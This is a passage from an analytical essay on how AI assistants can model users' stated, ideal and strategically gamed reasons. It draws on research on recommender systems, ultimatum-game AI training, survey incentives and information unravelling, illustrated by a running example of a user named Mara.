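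Frankfurt's unwilling addict takes a drug because he craves it, although he doesn't want the craving to move him. A model of what moves him would show a strong, reliable appetite for the drug, and an assistant that relied on the model would order him more of it. Frankfurt contrasts the addict with a "wanton", someone who doesn't care which of his desires moves him. The first premise works for a wanton, because he has no preferences about his motives for the assistant to miss, but for anyone else it leaves those preferences out.

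Not every second-order desire calls for help. *Frankfurt's Theory* recounts his example of a psychologist who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving for drugs so that she can understand her patients, but doesn't want to take any. Similarly, Mara might wish she missed her father, because she would think better of herself if she did, but not want to spend any more Sundays with him. An assistant that booked a visit because of that wish would have mistaken a second-order desire for a second-order volition.

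### The same behaviour with different value to the person

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model the problem mathematically in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They begin with a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl away.

Their model describes someone scrolling through items on an online platform. Two decision-makers share control: an impulsive "system 1" and a far-sighted "system 2". After each item, system 1 wants another with probability *p*, and then the person carries on without deciding to. Otherwise system 2 chooses whether to stay. System 2 remains interested after each item with probability *q*. While it is interested, an item is worth *v* on average, and the time spent on any item could have earned *W* elsewhere. If the person visits the platform at all, then

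expected net benefit = (*v* − *W*) / (1 − *q*) − *pW* / (1 − *p*)

expected number of items = 1 / (1 − *q*) + *p* / (1 − *p*).

The first term in each formula covers the part of the session that system 2 wants. The second covers the items the person consumes after system 2 would prefer to stop.

Suppose *v* = 2, *W* = 1, *q* = 0.8 and *p* = 0. The person looks at 5 items on average and gains 5 units of benefit. The platform can raise the average to 8 items in two ways:

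- More interesting content raises *q* to 0.875, and the benefit rises to 8.
- More compulsive content raises *p* to 0.75, and the benefit falls to 2.

A platform that measures only average session length can't tell these apart. If it keeps making the content more compulsive, sessions peak at 10 items, when *p* is about 0.83 and the benefit has fallen to zero. Beyond that point, system 2 does better by staying away, and the person abruptly quits.

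Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how much time they want to spend. In the compulsive case, an honest person would say 5 items while consuming 8, and the platform could infer from the gap of 3 that *p* is 0.75. What people say they want can therefore add information that their behaviour lacks, although people can exaggerate here too. If someone said 4 to sound disciplined, the platform would put *p* at 0.8.

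An assistant that learns only from Mara's cancellations will get better at finding her a way out of visits. But Kleinberg and colleagues' model can't be used to show that her far-sighted preferences should take priority, because they assume this from the start by treating system 2's preferences as the person's real ones.

### Recommending what people wish they wanted

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when software follows people's ideals in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. They use "actual preference" for what a person feels drawn to, which Kleinberg and colleagues would assign to system 1, and "ideal preference" for what the person would like to want. Participants chose and rated news articles but did not have to justify anything.

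The researchers asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read each of 52 articles, and how much they would ideally want to. They used these ratings to train two sets of models, one for each kind of preference. In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants said how likely they were to read 42 of the articles or save them for later. The software then recommended one of the remaining ten. Depending on the group, this was the article the person was predicted to actually want most, the one they were predicted to ideally want most, or a random one.

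The two predictions picked the same article for many people, so the main comparison covers the 2,504 participants for whom the two differed. The figures are averages on a seven-point scale, except in the first and last rows.

| Outcome | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for having read it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
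| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their interests at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

People clicked less on the recommendations based on their ideals and enjoyed them less, but valued them more. In this group, the ideal-based software was more likely to suggest personal finance tips than a paternity scandal, while the other software was more likely to suggest the scandal.

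Each person in the experiment read one article, whether or not they had chosen it, so the results can't show whether people would keep following their ideals for months. The benefits are also self-reported. Someone who wants to be a person who reads about personal finance has a reason to say afterwards that the time was well spent, so some of the apparent benefit could be the same idealization measured again. The stated prices have the same problem, since nobody had to pay them.

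The ideals in the study were also easy to live up to. Among people in the training data who would have received two different recommendations, the ideal-based article scored about 15 points higher on ideal preference (65 against 50 on a 100-point scale) but only about 4 points lower on actual preference (52 against 57). Mara dreads her ideal Sunday, so the experiment provides little evidence about how she would feel if her assistant booked it.

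### Where an AI's portrait and a self-portrait disagree

An assistant has to infer a person's ideals and motives from whatever they happen to tell it. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) examined how well a language model can do this from ordinary conversation. Twenty people chatted for about a month with Day, a chatbot set up to behave like a curious friend, with no instructions to look for values. They sent it 159 messages on average. They also completed a standard 57-item questionnaire covering 19 values, such as tradition, achievement and care for nature, and were told to "answer based on who you are, not who you'd like to be". A language model then answered the same questionnaire for each person using only the chats, and the participants went through the results in a two-hour interview. All of this evidence is self-description, not justification for particular acts.

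On the six-point scale, the model's answers matched people's own exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. The rank correlation between the two sets of value scores was about 0.58. Two people choosing at random from six options would land within a point of each other 44% of the time, and real answers cluster, which makes chance agreement even more likely. For freedom of thought, 75% of the model's answers came within a point, but agreement was only 0.01 on a measure that corrects for chance, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. The model had apparently learned that people in general value thinking for themselves, but not which of these people valued it more. Agreement on the same measure was highest for humility, at 0.48.

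In a blind comparison of the two value charts, 15 of the 20 participants thought the chart from their own questionnaire represented them better, and five preferred the model's.

Some of the gaps were systematic. The model overstated how much people valued autonomy and understated how much they valued tradition and power. Yun and colleagues think it probably inherited this bias from its training data. Self-flattery is unlikely to explain the gap on power, since few people would claim to want power in order to look good. The gap on tradition matters for Mara because an assistant with this bias would underrate her sense of duty to her father before she had said anything about him.

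The disputes had several causes. In three cases, the model had misread its evidence. One participant rated himself 5 for wanting to be wealthy, but the model gave him 2, partly because he had mentioned eating a cheap kebab. Another rejected a score of 5 for wanting power over others, which the model had based on his habit of teasing the chatbot with probing questions. A third had described herself as embarrassed to exist, so the model gave her the maximum score for wanting to avoid being shamed. She had given herself 3 because she didn't much care what other people thought of her. In other cases, participants attributed the disagreement to their own questionnaire answers. Two realised that they had misunderstood items, and one thought that Korean respondents like her tend to choose the middle of a scale.

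In one dispute that fits neither pattern, a historian rated herself 5 for caring about nature, and the model gave her 2. She thought the low score was fair because she cares a lot but does little about it. Her 5 reflected what she endorses, while the model's 2 was closer to what she does. Calling either number an error assumes that the questionnaire was meant to measure what the other one reflects.

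The same goes for Mara. If "work" is a claim about why she cancelled, her behaviour in quiet weeks can show that it is wrong. If it expresses a standard she accepts, missing a visit doesn't refute it, because people fall short of standards they really hold. But if she feels bad about missed visits, or has sometimes gone when it was hard to, that suggests she means it.

Asking her to settle the matter by looking at the assistant's evidence is less reliable than it seems. In Yun and colleagues' study, a doctoral student had rated the security of his country 5 out of 6. The model gave him 2 because he had never mentioned it. After reading the model's explanation, he seemed to accept that he didn't think about it. Never mentioning something to a chatbot is poor evidence of not valuing it, but the explanation was fluent enough to make him doubt his own answer. People also shape how they come across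 in chats, so a chat history that disagrees with a questionnaire doesn't necessarily show the real person.

### Borrowed ideals and reasons for show

Following aspirations also has dangers. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) use the term meta-preferences for what people prefer their preferences to be. They think any ethical account of changing people's preferences needs meta-preferences, but they warn that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong first-order preference. Mara, for example, may mildly approve of monthly visits but intensely dread them.

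The calm, reflective self is not always the more authentic one. Many theories equate a person's interests with what they would want with full information, enough time and no pressure. Franklin and colleagues point out that choosing those conditions already expresses a meta-preference, and that some people feel their true preferences emerge in emotional moments. If Mara's father is cruel to her when they quarrel, her dread may be a better guide to her interests than her idea of a good daughter.

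Mara may have taken that idea from someone else, such as an aunt who keeps count of the visits. If the assistant acts on it, Mara will visit more, and Franklin and colleagues note that behaviour shapes preferences as well as being shaped by them. After a year she might sincerely endorse monthly visits, and the assistant's guess would look correct because the assistant had helped make it so. Franklin and colleagues also argue that people have preferences about how their preferences change, and Mara might well object to acquiring this one through visits the assistant scheduled.

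Finally, she may have no wish to visit and have said "work" only for show. This is impression management, and an assistant that acted on her answer would commit her to an ideal she only wanted to appear to hold.

The first premise still fails despite these worries, because ignoring aspirations isn't neutral either. Franklin and colleagues cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that observation alone can't reveal both what someone prefers and how rationally they pursue it, so an assistant also has to assume something about the person's values. If it treats each cancellation as what Mara really wants, it has assumed that her avoidance isn't a lapse.

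### Keeping two entries

One remedy is for the person-model to keep two entries for an action, one for what moved the person and one for what they endorse, each with its own evidence. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) argues that stated preferences can't simply replace behaviour, since people often can't explain their preferences, but that adding them could help recommendations match what people would want on reflection. Combining stated preferences and behaviour into a single score, however, would hide conflicts between them.

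With two entries, one answer can count differently towards each. Suppose that among people avoiding a visit, 40% of those who endorse regular visits blame work, compared with 20% of those who don't, and that the two groups are equally large. Overall, 30% of avoiders blame work, so hearing "work" again puts the probability of real work pressure at 0.75. But if Mara is in fact avoiding the visit, the same answer raises the probability that she endorses visiting from 0.5 to 0.67:

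0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.67.

Discounting would have discarded this second piece of information. That information depends on the gap between 40% and 20%. If people who only want to look dutiful also blame work 40% of the time, the answer gives no evidence about what she endorses, and the probability stays at 0.5.

The choice is harder when the entries support opposite actions. Mara's father writes that he is free next Sunday and would like an answer tonight. By now the assistant is fairly sure both that she has been avoiding him and that she wants to be someone who visits. The entry for what moved her supports declining, while the one for what she endorses supports accepting. Averaging them into a single score would give a result near indifference, and a small change in either estimate would decide whether the answer is yes.

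From the two entries, the assistant can tell that Mara is conflicted rather than indifferent. It can ask whether she wants to accept and, knowing about the dread, suggest a version she might manage, such as lunch at a restaurant with her brother. If it had accepted "work" as her reason, it would have suggested a quiet week, and she would have had the same quarrel.

If Mara can't be reached, the assistant should keep Sunday free without promising anything to her father. She can easily use a free afternoon for something else, but a second cancellation would hurt him and embarrass her. The assistant should accept on her behalf only if she has told it in advance to hold her to these visits, because then she will have chosen for herself which entry takes priority. An excuse she gave after a missed visit isn't permission to do so.

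The two entries alone don't show which should take priority. They would look the same whether her father were merely irritable or cruel, and Mara would be right to go in the first case and perhaps right to stay away in the second. Keeping the entries separate leaves that judgement to her, but it means asking her more questions. Some will be unwelcome, since few people want an assistant to point out that they avoid their father.

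## Answers chosen for their effect on what the assistant does next

Mara orders a Thai takeaway because she got home late and was too tired to cook, which happens about once a month. When her assistant asks why she ordered it, she says it was "a one-off". She thinks the real reason would prompt the assistant to suggest a takeaway every time she works late, and she wants to avoid that nuisance rather than to look disciplined.

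Mara's answer is a gamed reason, meant only to get the AI to leave her evenings alone. In the AI assessment effect, by contrast, people mostly want to impress the AI. Most of the evidence on gaming comes from people choosing songs or dividing money, so it covers how people behave rather than how they justify their behaviour.

### Naive and strategic users

*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) models this behaviour on platforms that recommend songs or videos. In each round *t*, the platform shows an item *Z*ₜ, and the user responds with some behaviour *B*ₜ, such as listening for 50 seconds and pressing "like", and gets a payoff *U*(*Z*ₜ, *B*ₜ). The user also has a belief about how the algorithm uses their responses so far to choose the next item.

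A naive user picks whatever is best right now:

choose *B*ₜ to maximise *U*(*Z*ₜ, *B*ₜ).

A strategic user picks a way of responding, π, for its expected total over all *T* rounds:

choose π to maximise E[Σ *U*(*Z*ₜ, *B*ₜ)], summed over *t* = 1 to *T*.

A strategic user also considers how today's response will affect later items. Someone who would enjoy a cat video may scroll past it because they believe watching it would fill their feed with cats. If they think the platform counts likes but ignores viewing time, they can watch the video without liking it. When there is only one round, a strategic user responds the same way as a non-strategic one.

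In Mara's case, *Z* is a question or suggestion from the assistant and *B* is her reply. Suppose saying "I was too tired to cook" is immediately worth 1 to her, because it takes no thought and she would rather be honest, and saying "a one-off" is worth 0. She believes the true answer will bring four unwanted suggestions over the next month, each worth −0.5 to her, and that "a one-off" will bring none.

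- "I was too tired to cook": 1 − (4 × 0.5) = −1
- "A one-off": 0

Mara tells the truth if she is naive but not if she is strategic. If she expected only one suggestion, the true answer would be worth 0.5 in total, and even a strategic Mara would give it.

Her answer depends on what she believes about the assistant, even if she is wrong. If she thinks it uses reasons to plan dinners, she will say "a one-off" even if it never does. A strategic user like her can know exactly what she wants and still hide it, unlike the users in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, who are torn between an impulsive and a far-sighted self.

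Researchers can test two of the model's predictions without knowing anyone's true tastes. If people are strategic, they should behave differently when they hear a different account of how the algorithm learns, and when they learn that recommendations will follow. Neither piece of information should change how a naive user behaves.

### An experiment with a music player

Cen and colleagues tested both predictions with a music player they built. They recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657, after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or had extreme values in their data. Each person listened to songs in two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart them. The player chose the songs at random, regardless of what people did. The groups differed only in what the researchers told them.

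Half the participants read that the study was testing a music discovery algorithm, which would recommend songs to them at the end. The other half read that the researchers wanted to learn what music the general population likes. Before the second session, the researchers also told some participants that the algorithm learned by giving more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it gave more weight to how long people spent on each song, and simply asked the rest to behave as they would on Spotify or Pandora.

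On average, people used likes or dislikes on 11.7 songs if they had read that likes and dislikes counted, and on 6.4 if they had read that listening time counted. Cen and colleagues report this in their summary as 1.9 times as many, but the two averages give a ratio of about 1.8. People who read no description fell in between, about three songs from either group.

The promise of recommendations also led people to like or dislike 3.6 more songs, make 3.0 more skips within the first five seconds of a song, click the player's other controls 6.9 more times, and spend less time on each song. They seem to have given up some listening pleasure to get through more songs and give the algorithm more to learn from, as the strategic model predicts. The increase in likes and dislikes was larger among people who used music platforms more than once a week (4.7, against 1.5 for others), who presumably had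 more to gain from good recommendations.

Participants in an experiment sometimes do what they think the researchers want, which psychologists call a demand effect. Someone who reads that likes count may press "like" just to be obliging. Cen and colleagues argue that this can't be the main explanation. Each person saw only one account of the study's purpose, so they could hardly have guessed that the researchers expected more clicks from people awaiting recommendations. People also changed behaviour that their instructions hadn't mentioned. For example, those who read about listening time used fewer likes. The promise of recommendations led younger people mainly to skip more and older people mainly to click more, although everyone had read the same text.

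The argument from the study's purpose is the most convincing. The argument from unmentioned behaviour is weaker, because telling people that listening time counts more implies that likes count less, and a participant who wants to help could act on that.

Another result fits the model poorly. Someone who expects no recommendations has no reason to care how the algorithm learns, so the descriptions should have mattered much less to the half who thought the study was about the general population. The researchers found no strong evidence of this difference, which they call surprising. They suggest that people carried over habits from real platforms. People may also have wanted to help the researchers learn, which would not improve their own recommendations. The effect of promising recommendations is therefore better evidence of self-interested behaviour than the more striking 1.9.

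The experiment also can't show whether any of the clicks were misleading. Strategic answers can be accurate. A person who likes twice as many songs may be reporting twice as many real preferences. Similarly, if Mara knew that the assistant learned from her reasons, she might give fuller and more accurate ones.

### Helping the assistant and steering it

Some strategic responses misreport what the person thinks. After the experiment, Cen and colleagues asked participants whether they ever tried to "talk" to their own algorithms or "hide" things from them. About 47% described doing so, 28% did not, and the remaining answers were unclear. These figures are rough because the question included examples of the behaviour, and because ChatGPT's classifications of the answers varied across ten separate sessions, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points on the 47%.

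One participant replied that during the study they had given a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, because they love the band and wanted more punk. They explained, "Sometimes you gotta play along with the algorithm". Another sometimes doesn't give a thumbs-up to a song they enjoy because it is the only one they like by that artist. A third clicks "like" on things they dislike on YouTube, and leaves videos playing in an empty room, so that the algorithm can't quite learn what they want.

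The Blink-182 fan was helping the algorithm learn. The thumbs-up misstated the fan's opinion of the song but conveyed their broader taste accurately, and a button for "more like this, but not this" would have made it unnecessary. Research on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning has formalized the idea that helpful people may reasonably teach with an unrepresentative example. The YouTube user was steering the algorithm for their own benefit and relied on its having an inaccurate model of them. A better button wouldn't change that, because this user doesn't want to give the algorithm accurate information.

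Exaggeration can even make people easier to tell apart. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes a theoretical model in which users choose their first items on a platform for the effect on later recommendations, and in doing so reveal their preferences clearly. Cen and colleagues note that, according to the same line of theory, people may have to exaggerate how they differ from other groups of users, a drawback that affects minorities in particular.

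Mara could have either aim when she says "one-off." If she would welcome a suggestion about once a month but thinks the assistant overreacts to single orders, she is correcting for that overreaction. If she is trying to convince it that she cooks every night so that it will stop commenting on her spending, she is steering it.

In both cases, her answer is a poor explanation but may be a good instruction. Suppose 200 people have just ordered a takeaway. For 100 of them it was a one-off, and none of these want suggestions. The other 100 order regularly, and half of them don't want suggestions either. If everyone answers honestly, 80 people in the first group and 10 in the second say "a one-off", and half of those 10 want suggestions. Now suppose all 50 regulars who don't want suggestions start saying it too.

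| Among people who say "a one-off" | Everyone honest | With gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 90 | 135 |
| It really was a one-off | 89% | 59% |
| They don't want suggestions | 94% | 96% |

When people choose an answer for its effect on the assistant, the answer becomes much less reliable about the past and slightly more reliable about what they want. This does no harm if the assistant uses the answer only to decide whether to suggest takeaways, but it does when the assistant uses it for other decisions. Suppose Mara calls a takeaway "a one-off" to stop the suggestions. If the assistant concludes that she cooks every night, it will order ingredients for seven dinners a week and she will throw some of them away. It would do better to treat her answer as a request to stop the suggestions, and leave open why she ordered.

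### Teaching an AI to be fair

People may also shape their behaviour for the sake of others who use the same system. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* describes earlier research on TikTok users who followed and shared certain accounts partly to influence other people's feeds, because they thought the platform was suppressing marginalised identities. A survey in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) has separate questions about influencing one's own recommendations and influencing other people's.

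The clearest experiments use the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often turn down low ones.

In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) had 213 people accept or reject 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. Half the offers came from an AI partner and half from a human. About half the participants learned that their choices would train an AI that they would meet in a later session. A picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI" reminded them of this in every round. These participants rejected more of the unfair offers ($3 or less) than the control group did. The two groups treated offers of $4 or more alike.

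Participants may have rejected offers because doing so could earn them more later. They received 5% of what they earned in one randomly chosen round, so refusing $3 cost them at most 15 cents. The later session paid 15%, so if their refusals taught the AI to offer $5 instead of $3, such a round would then be worth 30 cents more to them.

To test this, Treiman and colleagues ran a second experiment with more than 330 people and added a group who were told that only other participants would face the AI. People in this group could not improve their own future offers, but they also rejected more unfair offers than the control group. The researchers found no difference between their rejection rate and that of people training an AI they would face themselves.

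Treiman and colleagues suggest that the effect may have arisen because people wanted to make the AI treat others fairly, or hoped that others would do the same for them. They also point out that people might be less generous with more than a few cents at stake. The webcam picture may also have made people feel watched and so more concerned about their image. Nobody told participants how the AI would learn from their choices, so they had to guess.

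### When fairness costs money twice

In the 2023 experiments, rejecting low offers could serve both fairness and self-interest. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) separated these motives in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* by having the AI learn to respond to proposals instead. It would respond to proposals in a follow-up session, where some participants would make the proposals themselves.

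Someone who wants as much money as possible should then accept every offer. Suppose the offer is $2. Accepting it earns $2 now and may teach the AI to accept low offers, so that the person can later propose to keep $8. Rejecting it earns nothing now and may teach the AI to reject anything less than an even split, which would leave the person with $5 later. Leaving aside the bonus rates, accepting would earn $10 over the two sessions, compared with $5 for rejecting.

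Across three experiments, participants rejected unfair offers even though rejection lowered their earnings both times, which is hard to explain as calculated gain. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people training an AI tend to rely on intuition, guided by the social norm against accepting an insulting split, instead of working out what they will get from the training.

The evidence that people don't calculate is stronger than the evidence that they rely on intuition. People can also decide after careful thought that an AI ought to refuse unfair offers. Psychologists disagree about which kind of thinking leads people to reject such offers themselves. *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers* reviews studies in which people who had better impulse control or took longer to decide rejected more unfair offers.

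Participants may not even have been trying to teach the AI anything. *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, from Washington University in St. Louis, reports that the researchers had not asked about motives in their 2024 experiments. In it, Wouter Kool, one of the three researchers, suggests that participants "may not really be thinking about the future consequences". But a general dislike of unfair offers can't fully explain the results, since people in the control groups presumably had it too. Hearing about the training must have added something, whether a wish to teach or just a reminder of how one ought to behave.

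People could also choose the reasons they give to influence what the assistant does next. Suppose Mara ordered from a small family restaurant because she had a voucher, but tells the assistant that she wanted to support a local business, hoping it will learn to suggest such places to everyone. This looks like an idealized reason, given to make her look good, but changing one condition at a time would separate the two motives. If Mara wanted to look good, she would drop the claim once she was sure that nobody could connect it with her. If she wanted to teach a norm, she would still make the claim anonymously, but would have no reason to make it to an assistant that never learned from it. Her claim would then still be evidence of what she endorses, though it would reveal little about why she ordered.

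### A habit that outlasts its purpose

The same researchers found that people may continue to behave strategically after the reason for it has gone. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments in which people again changed their behaviour to train an AI to make fair proposals. The researchers then invited them back to play and told them that their responses would not train an AI this time. Those who had trained the AI before kept behaving the same way.

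Treiman and colleagues interpret this as a habit. Participants might also have wanted to be consistent, or not quite believed that the training was over. Whatever the cause, this behavior complicates the usual test for a motivated answer, which is whether the person would answer differently if the answer had a different use. After saying "a one-off" on enough Thursdays, Mara may say it to anyone who asks. Her answer would then count as unmotivated under the test, even though she adopted it to influence the assistant.

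Switching learning off for a week isn't enough to show a developer how people answer when they aren't trying to influence the assistant. People who have never used an assistant that learns from their answers would be a better comparison.

### How the form of a question changes the incentive

Economists have studied a related problem in surveys that ask people what they would pay for something, such as a better water supply. In *Incentive and Information Properties of Preference Questions*, Carson and Groves (2010) defend and extend their 2007 framework. They call a question consequential if respondents believe that their answers might influence a decision they care about. Respondents then have a reason to give whatever answer gets them the outcome they want. If their answers can't affect anything they care about, every answer serves them equally well, so economic theory doesn't predict what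 they will say.

Whether people benefit from answering a consequential question truthfully depends on its format. In a yes-or-no vote on a water project at a fixed price, where each "yes" can only make the project more likely, someone who thinks the project is worth the price has nothing to gain by voting "no", however others vote. Such a question is incentive compatible, meaning that truthful answers are in the respondent's own interest. Carson and Groves cite a Rhode Island case in which 48% of people supported a water supply measure in a survey and 46% in a later binding vote at the same price of $250.

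Other question formats give people a reason to exaggerate. If a charity asks people whether they would give to a new park, saying "yes" makes the park more likely, and they can still give nothing later. Similarly, if people say they would buy a new product, it is more likely to reach the shops, and they don't have to buy it. Carson and Groves report that surveys overestimate donations and sales of new products, as their framework predicts.

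Adding a third option can also give people a reason not to answer truthfully. Suppose a voter prefers C to A and A to B, where A is the status quo. If she thinks C can't win, she may vote for A to stop B from winning.

Mara is in a similar position when the assistant asks why she ordered a takeaway. She would like a suggestion about once a month, but would rather have none than one every time she works late. The true reason should lead to monthly suggestions, but she doubts the assistant can be that restrained and expects it to suggest a takeaway whenever she works late. So she says the order was "a one-off" and gets no suggestions.

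The voter can't do much about her doubts, because the result depends on other people, but the assistant can do something about Mara's. It could ask how often she would like takeaway suggestions and offer "about once a month" as an answer. If it does what she chooses and uses the answer for nothing else, she has no reason to choose anything but what she wants. However, the assistant would learn only how often she wants the suggestions. It wouldn't know that tiredness was the cause, so it would have no reason to suggest an easy recipe the next time she works late.

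Promising that an answer will have no effect is another way to remove the reason for gaming it. By Carson and Groves' reasoning, it also removes any practical reason to answer carefully. In *Consequentiality*, Carson, Groves and List (2014) tested their theory in a field experiment where people voted on whether to provide a public good. The results matched the theory's predictions, and the three researchers doubt that experiments with inconsequential questions reveal much about surveys that matter to people. Still, people don't answer at random when nothing depends on their answers. Participants in Morris and colleagues' study gave quite accurate descriptions of their choices of homes, even though they had no bonus for accuracy.

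### From clicks to reasons

The music-player and ultimatum-game experiments measured clicks and choices, and Carson and Groves write about preferences, so people may game the reasons they give either more or less than these results suggest.

People may game the reasons they give an assistant less than they game signals such as likes, partly because a false reason is a lie. Few people would feel guilty about pressing "like" on a song they dislike, since that doesn't assert anything to anyone. Telling an assistant "It was a one-off" when it wasn't is closer to deceiving someone, and some people will avoid that even with software. One of Cen and colleagues' participants said they were "pretty (and blatantly) honest" about their feelings, although it sometimes got them into trouble.

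On the other hand, Mara loses almost nothing by giving a false reason. She only has to type a few words, whereas the responders in the ultimatum game gave up money and the Blink-182 fan risked hearing more songs like one they hated. She can also be more precise, because a sentence can rule out takeaways on late evenings, while a dislike can only count against one restaurant.

Users also have to guess how an assistant learns, whereas Cen and colleagues told participants what their algorithm took into account. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* describes users who rely on "folk theories" of how platforms work. If Mara believes the word "work" stops reminders and her husband believes it brings more of them, gaming will bias their answers in opposite directions. An assistant that applied the same correction to everyone would then increase the bias in one person's answers.

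An experiment on reasons would have to keep the action and its cause the same while varying what people expect their answers to lead to. For example, researchers could let people order lunch through an app and make one dish much cheaper one day, so that price explains most of the extra orders. They would then ask people why they chose it. They would tell some participants that their reasons determine next week's menu, and others that the reasons are only for the researchers' records. Within each group, they would tell some that the app responds mainly to price and others that it responds mainly to taste.

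If people chose their reasons to influence the app, the description of the app should affect the answers of those whose menu depended on them and have little effect on the others. Cen and colleagues looked for that pattern in clicks and didn't find it. In a study of reasons, the same pattern would distinguish people who want a better lunch from people who are telling the researchers what they seem to want to hear.

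## Withheld reasons and what an assistant can infer from silence

When the assistant asks Mara why she cancelled the visit to her father, she can hide the real reason by declining to answer, without giving a false one. If people who avoid their fathers decline more often than people who are busy, her silence is evidence that she is avoiding him. But if the assistant acts on that evidence, she can no longer keep her reason private by staying silent.

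### Refusals, vague answers and minor reasons

Suppose Mara stayed away because she dreaded a quarrel. She could refuse to explain ("I'd rather not say"), answer vaguely ("It just didn't suit") or give a reason that is true but minor ("I had accounts to finish", though they would have taken only an hour).

Of these replies, a refusal misleads the assistant least, even though it seems the least cooperative, because the assistant knows that it is missing something. A vague answer can pass for a full one, so the assistant may record a scheduling problem. The minor reason distorts the person-model most, because the assistant can't distinguish it from a complete answer. The assistant would infer work pressure as strongly as it would from an honest answer of "work".

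People can withhold a reason without wanting to deceive anyone. Mara might happily tell a friend about the quarrels but not want a record of them in an account that her husband also uses. She might also be protecting someone else. If the quarrels are about money her father borrowed from her brother, explaining herself means revealing their finances, which neither has agreed to. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) warn in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* that chatbot users can disclose details about friends and relatives without those people's knowledge.

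Or she may not want a few bad Sundays to define her. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed ChatGPT users what a language model could infer about them from their own conversations. The model described one participant's single request as an ongoing habit. She objected that something she mentions once turns into "a large core memory", and wanted to reply that she had only asked one time. Mara could reasonably fear that "I dreaded the quarrel" would turn into "avoids her father", and that the assistant would keep that description after they had made up.

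### How silence can give everything away

Economists have an argument that withholding information shouldn't work. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each developed a version of it in 1981 for sellers who know more about their goods than buyers do. In Milgrom's paper, *Good News and Bad News*, buyers conclude that anything a salesman withholds about his product is unfavourable.

The same logic applies to excuses if people can prove them. Suppose four guests cancel dinner with the same host. Each has a different reason and a document that proves it. The host rates excuses from 0 to 9, and every guest wants a high rating:

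- a letter from a hospital: 9
- a notice that the train was cancelled: 6
- an email from a manager asking the guest to stay late: 3
- a ticket for a concert that evening: 0

The host knows the four reasons, but not which guest has which. If nobody showed a document, the host would give each guest the average, 4.5. The guests with the hospital letter and the train notice would get higher ratings by showing their documents, so they do. The host now knows that a silent guest has either the email or the ticket, and lowers the rating for silence to 1.5. The guest with the email would get 3 by showing it, so she does. Only the concertgoer is left, so the host rates her silence at 0, the same rating she would get for showing the ticket.

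Economists call this unravelling. The host learned every reason without making anyone speak. But the guest with the email would have been better off if everyone had kept quiet, because she would have got 4.5. She disclosed her reason voluntarily, but only because the other guests' choices had made silence worse for her.

### Why reasons rarely unravel

The argument depends on proof, and people can rarely prove their reasons. Mara's calendar proves that her firm was closing its books, but not that this is why she stayed away. Even the hospital letter shows only that the guest was ill, and he might have skipped the dinner anyway. When reasons can't be proved, the concertgoer can say that her train was cancelled. Her excuse is then cheap talk, a statement that she can make without penalty and that nobody can check, so the host has no sound basis for treating silence as the worst case.

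Unravelling also requires the host to know that every guest has something to show. Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that investors often can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news, which lets managers with bad news hide among those with none. Suppose there are eight guests, two with each reason, and one from each pair has lost the document. The four without documents have to stay silent whatever their reason. If the guests who still have the email and the ticket stay silent too, the six silent guests deserve an average of

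(9 + 6 + 3 + 0 + 3 + 0) / 6 = 3.5.

The guest with the email would get only 3 by showing it, so she keeps it to herself, and the unravelling stops halfway.

In Mara's case, the equivalent of a lost document is a reason that she doesn't know. Someone who can't say why she cancelled may be telling the truth, and an assistant that assumed the worst would misjudge her. But people who don't know their reasons often give one anyway, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did. Fewer of them stay silent than one might expect, so someone who is withholding a reason is less likely to be mistaken for one of them.

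Mara may also be silent because she never opened the notification. Suppose that people who read the question decline 40% of the time if they are avoiding a visit and 20% of the time if work kept them away. Silence then raises the probability of avoidance from 0.5 to 0.67. But if half of all questions go unread, silence occurs 70% of the time under avoidance and 60% of the time under work pressure, and the probability rises only to 0.54. Declining may also be weaker evidence when an AI asks the question. In Guven and colleagues' interviews, some students skipped an AI's questions, but none skipped a human's.

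Finally, the dinner guests all wanted a high rating, so the host knew which reason was worst. Mara, by contrast, cares more about what the assistant does next than about what it thinks of her. One user might hide tiredness to prevent takeaway suggestions, while another might hide a tight budget because he still wants them. To assume the worst when a user gives no reason, an assistant would first have to know what that user wanted to avoid.

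### An experiment on reading silence

People don't fully follow the theory even where it should apply. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested it in a simple laboratory game in which one player had private information and could disclose it to another. Players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so receivers should have been suspicious of silence. Many were not suspicious enough unless they got repeated feedback.

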